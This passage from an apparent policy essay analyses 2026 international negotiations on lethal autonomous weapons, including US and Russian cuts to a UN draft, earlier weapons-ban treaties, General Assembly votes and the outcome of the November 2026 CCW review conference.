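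In public, both delegations spoke favourably of the latest draft. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, Russia welcomed it as a step in the right direction. The American delegate was satisfied with its combination of prohibitions and regulation, and said the remaining work was mainly technical, to ensure that the text stated the law accurately. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium warned that further cuts could upset the compromise.

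By then, In den Bosch himself had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters from the draft. An earlier version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contained a provision against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.

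The larger cuts came on the last day, behind closed doors. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Over roughly 15 hours, American and Russian diplomats, with about 10 lawyers on each side, worked through the text so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The diplomats removed the requirement that weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, the duty to take ethical considerations into account, and the provision for people to verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

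Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates that week to keep provisions on traceable and explainable systems, which would help investigators determine why a weapon attacked, but these were removed too. According to IANS, the organisation said that Russia and the United States had weakened widely supported provisions, and that the final report also dropped references to design and development and replaced references to international law with references to humanitarian law alone.

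Neither government answered the *Post*'s questions. The newspaper and Human Rights Watch agree on who was responsible, so the general account is credible, but they do not establish which delegation asked for which cut. Other states wanted some of the same changes. Turkey had objected openly on the first day to the reference to international law in general, and it wanted weapons to be only "adequately" predictable and reliable.

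The group adopted the report by consensus. The report still describes human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law and still restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, despite the cuts. However, the text is now closer to the American formula of 2012, with a general requirement for human involvement and less detail about what that means.

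### Different reasons for the same cuts

The United States can give a legal explanation for part of its opposition. It never ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so its lawyers have reason to resist wording that treats the protocol's rules as binding on all states. Russia is a party to the protocol and cannot make this argument on its own behalf. Some delegations also thought that the draft used terms with no agreed meaning in humanitarian law.

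Legal accuracy does not explain why the ethical provision had to be removed from a non-binding document, or why American diplomats opposed standards that their own military had accepted. Tan notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble the deleted ones. Perhaps Washington will follow such standards only as long as it can change them on its own. It may also have wanted to avoid endorsing language in Geneva that the Pentagon was about to drop from the directive. The timing fits the second explanation, but no published document confirms it.

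The deletions are consistent with Russia's long-standing argument that states should decide for themselves what control requires, since each deleted safeguard specified part of those requirements. Russia has also published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that its diplomats could be accused of contradicting.

The difference affects what each country might accept. An American government that kept the 2023 directive could easily endorse an international text modelled on it, provided that the text created no new legal duties. The present government seems less willing. The United States supported a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but Hiebert reports that it refused to sign the one at the next summit, in Spain. Russia also refused. Russia would gain little from a text modelled on the American directive, because even a mild common standard would limit the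 discretion it wants to keep.

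## Making rules without the agreement of the major powers

Bode and colleagues did not expect China, Russia and the United States to accept binding rules soon, so they proposed that other states write rules without them. States could vote in the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty there, where a two-thirds majority can be enough. Or a group of willing governments could set up its own forum, as Canada did for landmines. Either way, no single country could veto the result. States from the Global South could take the lead, since many of them already favour a treaty.

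The researchers think the major developers would probably not join a treaty, but argue that it would help make autonomous weapons illegitimate even in countries that refused to sign it. It is fairly clear from history that states can make treaties without the major powers, but it is much harder to say whether those treaties change the behaviour of the countries that stay out.

### Four treaties that got past objections

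States negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, under a consensus rule. On the last day of the final conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, though China joined in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed but never ratified. This route was quick because the supporters already had a finished treaty to vote on. For autonomous weapons there is only the expert group's set of elements, which American and Russian diplomats pared down in September 2026.

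Governments negotiated the ban on landmines outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban the weapons. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they still had to negotiate. They finished it in time. The United States came to the final negotiations in Oslo and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula. It could have held out for one in the CCW, but the other governments in Oslo refused and it withdrew.

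Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. When a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin 18 months later. By comparison, CCW members have been discussing autonomous weapons for 12 years.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went furthest in making rules without the major powers. In July 2017, 122 states adopted it at a conference set up by the General Assembly, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. States from the Global South were central to the negotiations, which is one reason Bode and colleagues see it as a possible model. They slightly overstate its support by writing that a majority of UN members had signed it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First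 Committee*, only 95 of the 193 had signed by October 2025. Later that year, 119 states voted for a resolution supporting the treaty, slightly fewer than had adopted it eight years earlier.

### Do such treaties change outsiders?

The argument that rules can restrain states that reject them rests on stigma. If most governments regard a weapon as illegitimate, a state that uses it suffers political damage, and companies become reluctant to make it. The best evidence comes from landmines. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it stopped making them in 1997 and barely used them in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The legal trade in them almost ended. But some of this restraint came before the treaty. The United States had already stopped exporting the mines in 1992, so the campaign for a ban may have had as much effect as the ban itself.

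The war in Ukraine tested the stigma. President Biden sent Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in November 2024. He called the first decision very difficult, and his officials defended it at length, so the ban probably made it politically harder, though not enough to change it. Russia, which like the United States has joined neither treaty, has used both weapons on a large scale.

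The nuclear ban has had even less visible effect on outsiders. On the day states adopted it, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. The French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, whom Bode and colleagues cite, objects that the treaty puts no pressure on states "convinced of the utility" of nuclear weapons. The same could be true of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which China, Russia and the United States all expect to matter in future wars.

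In 2025, after the article appeared, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine, and their governments no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia kept. This damages the stigma argument more than American indifference does, because supporters of the ban expected members' restraint to spread to outsiders, and instead Russia's conduct persuaded members to leave.

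The same fear affects the debate on autonomous weapons. Of the five, all except Finland abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. So did Ukraine. By 2025 only Poland among them was still abstaining.

Software makes compliance harder to check. When a member of the landmine treaty destroys its stockpile, observers can count the mines. An army might comply with a ban on autonomous targeting by changing a setting in a loitering munition, then change it back when a war starts. Shaming a government for breaking the rule requires evidence that it did so, and the dispute over the Kargu-2 showed how hard that is to get. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that verification would work differently than for nuclear weapons but do not explain how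 outsiders would detect a violation. Records of who approved each strike would help, if states agreed to keep them and show them to investigators.

A treaty without the major powers would therefore mainly affect its own members, by changing which weapons they buy and export and how they train their crews. That could still matter considerably, because many armed forces besides the largest three now operate weapons with autonomous features.

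### The case for staying in the CCW

All three powers belong to the CCW, and its protocols can bind them. None of them joined the Ottawa landmine treaty, but all three accepted the CCW's weaker protocol on mines and its separate protocol banning blinding lasers. A modest rule might protect more civilians than a strict one if the largest armies accept only the modest rule.

Russia and China also prefer this forum. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the expert group was the best and only place for the subject, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum. Each country has a veto there, which makes their preference easy to understand. As Løvold points out, the CCW's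 members last adopted a protocol in 2003, and it deals with explosives left behind after a war. Human Rights Watch (2024) favours the General Assembly partly because every UN member can take part, while 67 are outside the CCW.

States that want the major powers involved could settle for promises instead of law. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. The same month the Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to Just Security, later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and Kenya plans to host a fourth in April 2027. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it.

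Hiebert reports that an expert commission advising REAIM recommended that people remain responsible for military AI from design to use, and that no AI program be able to authorise a nuclear strike. The main argument for a voluntary text is that the major powers will sign it, but China and the United States both declined to sign the 2026 declaration in A Coruña. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". All of them might be safer if everyone showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so.

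Some governments oppose UN wording that matches their own policy. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 all three, along with Russia, voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. They may have had other objections to the text, but the vote suggests that governments can reject a common rule even when they agree with its substance.

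### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what would follow the expert group's mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

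Løvold, of the pro-treaty campaign group Lex International, gives the most detailed account of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, which threw the conference into disarray. Schialer's proposal then won the support of a clear majority, and a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates still dispute. Suggested changes replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The proposal's main purpose was now to clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

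On Friday afternoon delegates received a new draft calling for a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

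The majority made several concessions during the night. The "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument without that presumption. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3.30 the draft no longer included prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

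The conference adopted this version before dawn. It gives states two years to develop rules and leaves open whether those rules will be legally binding, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A diplomat who attended said that a protocol at least "remains a possibility". Løvold calls the result a non-committal process that lets either Russia or the United States veto any later move towards binding rules.

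The wording supports some of the diplomat's optimism. In 2021 the previous review conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". States are now supposed to elaborate an instrument. They must still agree on it by consensus, so Russia can do in 2028 what it did in 2026. The United States got a shorter timetable than it wanted but avoided any commitment to a treaty, and the reported objections in the last hours came from Russia.

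### A majority without a leader

In New York, where no country has a veto over General Assembly resolutions, the three powers have voted as follows on autonomous weapons.

| Year | For–against–abstaining | China | Russia | United States | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | Against | For | A report by the UN secretary-general |
| 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | Against | For | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
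| 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 (committee vote) | 163–5–9 | Not against; whether it voted for or abstained is unclear | Against | Against | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

The first three results are from the full General Assembly, and the last is from its disarmament committee, which votes first. The American position changed most. The United States supported the 2023 resolution, as Jiji Press' *国連、「AI兵器」で初の総会決議 議論加速へ、152カ国賛成* (2023) reported, but was among the opponents two years later. The requests had become more demanding by then, but the change of government in 2025 probably mattered more, since the United States also voted that year against a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva.

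A treaty could pass easily with as much support as the 2026 resolution, which received 163 of the 168 votes cast for or against, 51 more than a two-thirds majority requires. But its supporters were asking the CCW to negotiate, and some of them might oppose taking the subject elsewhere. In Geneva, Reuters counted only around 100 states in favour of binding rules.

So far the General Assembly has only discussed the subject. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that the 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that non-governmental organisations could also attend. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* adds that regional forums from Latin America to Africa have issued joint statements calling for regulation. On the last day of the review conference, some campaigners called for a separate treaty process. No state appears to have begun one since, and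 the reports name no government that has offered to lead it.

Campaigners had similar hopes in December 2021, after the previous review conference failed to agree on negotiations. Amnesty International UK compared the situation to the deadlocks that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the failure as the best opportunity in years. In the five years that followed, no government led negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, as Canada had for landmines and Norway had for cluster munitions.

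The most likely leaders of a separate treaty are among the seven countries that wanted a protocol in 2027. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also helped lead the push for the nuclear ban, and Brazil, Mexico and Panama could provide the Global South leadership that Bode and colleagues hoped for. But on the conference's last day the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, pleaded for compromise, saying "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Britain, France and Germany, which joined both the landmine and cluster munition bans, reportedly resisted a binding law in November. If they stayed out, a separate treaty would start with less support from major arms producers than either of those bans had.

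### What a rule would have to contain

A 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross gives states a starting point for negotiations in any forum. As Bode and colleagues describe it, the proposal would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people. It would restrict all others, for example by limiting their types of target and how long and over what area they operate. The researchers see growing support for combining prohibitions with restrictions, and cite a statement by 70 states at the General Assembly in October 2022.

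Under such rules, an army could still send a loitering munition to search a valley for tanks, because the software is designed to detect the vehicle rather than the people inside. A munition that searched for human figures would be illegal. The army might also have to limit the tank search to 20 minutes and a few square kilometres. Investigators could partly check the time limit from the hardware, because a munition's fuel or battery limits how long it can fly, but they could not tell from the wreckage what search area the operator had set.

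These limits would make less difference to air defence. The Patriot batteries that killed the three airmen in 2003 were already working within similar limits.

Bode and colleagues write that the success of new rules will depend on how far those rules engage with norms already set in practice. They do not say what this would involve, but the Patriot case suggests that a treaty requiring only "human control" would change nothing, because armed forces could say that the operator at the console already provides it. The treaty would also have to require armed forces to prepare operators to question the system's output, and to give them the authority to hold fire.

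No crew can check each missile in a large salvo, so a rule would have to allow automatic fire. It could limit automatic fire to periods when commanders expect such an attack, and require crews to use semi-automatic mode the rest of the time.
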